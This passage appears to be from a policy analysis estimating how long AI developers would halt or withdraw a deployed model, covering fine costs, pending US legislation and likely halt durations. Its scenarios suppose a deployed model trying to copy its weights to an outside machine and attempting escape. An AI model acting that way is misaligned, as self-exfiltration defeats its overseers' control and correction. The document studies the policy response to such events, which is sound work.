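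The largest fine, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day. Rolling back all its recent models would cost Anthropic about $89 million a day in the middle case, so paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. Obeying would be cheaper if the order covered only Fable 5, since that rollback would cost about $13 million a day. A company that openly defied the government would risk more than the fine, but a penalty tied to revenue would better enforce the largest withdrawals.

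The bill was still in committee on 26 November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and in January he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Amodei also wants a federal law, but one that leaves states free to set stricter rules in most areas. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing in June. In his November essay, he proposed letting regulators block releases as well as a company's internal training and use.

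*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down. In 2027, Congress could therefore give the government a new power to order withdrawals, but only with his agreement or many Republican votes.

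### An estimated range

The ranges here are the reference's own judgement, not a published forecast.

**If one developer voluntarily withdraws a model, the halt would probably last three days to six weeks, most likely one to three weeks.** If the evidence is ambiguous, the chance that the developer withdraws the model at all is perhaps one in four, and it would more likely restrict some tools and keep selling. The chance rises to perhaps three in four if the developer has a clear record of a deployed model trying to copy its weights to an outside machine. The chance that a voluntary withdrawal lasts a full quarter is probably below one in ten.

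The lower end allows for an investigation that quickly finds an innocent explanation. Developers have recently needed about one to three weeks to build a filter or repair a leaky test environment. Several unrelated pressures build between the fourth and seventh weeks. OpenAI's committed customers gain a stronger case for leaving without paying the rest of what they promised, a rival becomes more likely to take the lead, and the halt begins to dominate the quarter's results. OpenAI's longest publicly dated hold on training, which cost it no current sales, lasted 39 days.

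A better fallback, or a larger lead than anyone seems to have now, could extend the range to two or three months. While OpenAI is still raising money, it would probably stop for less time than Anthropic, unless new investors refused to pay until they knew what had happened.

**A compelled or joint halt would last three weeks to six months, most likely one to three months.** Fable 5's 19-day halt is close to the minimum because the government's complaint was narrow and Anthropic could answer it with a filter. Officials would find it much harder to say when an escape attempt was resolved, and they would take the blame if they allowed the model back too early.

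A halt would probably last six months at most, because customers would be demanding a replacement and developers would by then have newer models to offer. The current US government is also unwilling to hold the industry back for long. A halt could last more than a year, as the 737 MAX grounding did, if a model had killed people or done enormous damage.

A joint halt is the least likely to begin, because competition law discourages an agreement and some developers would refuse to join. But it could last longer than a halt ordered against a single company, because the participants would not lose customers to one another. Any of these halts would probably end with a restricted model or a successor on sale before anyone could show that it wouldn't try to escape.
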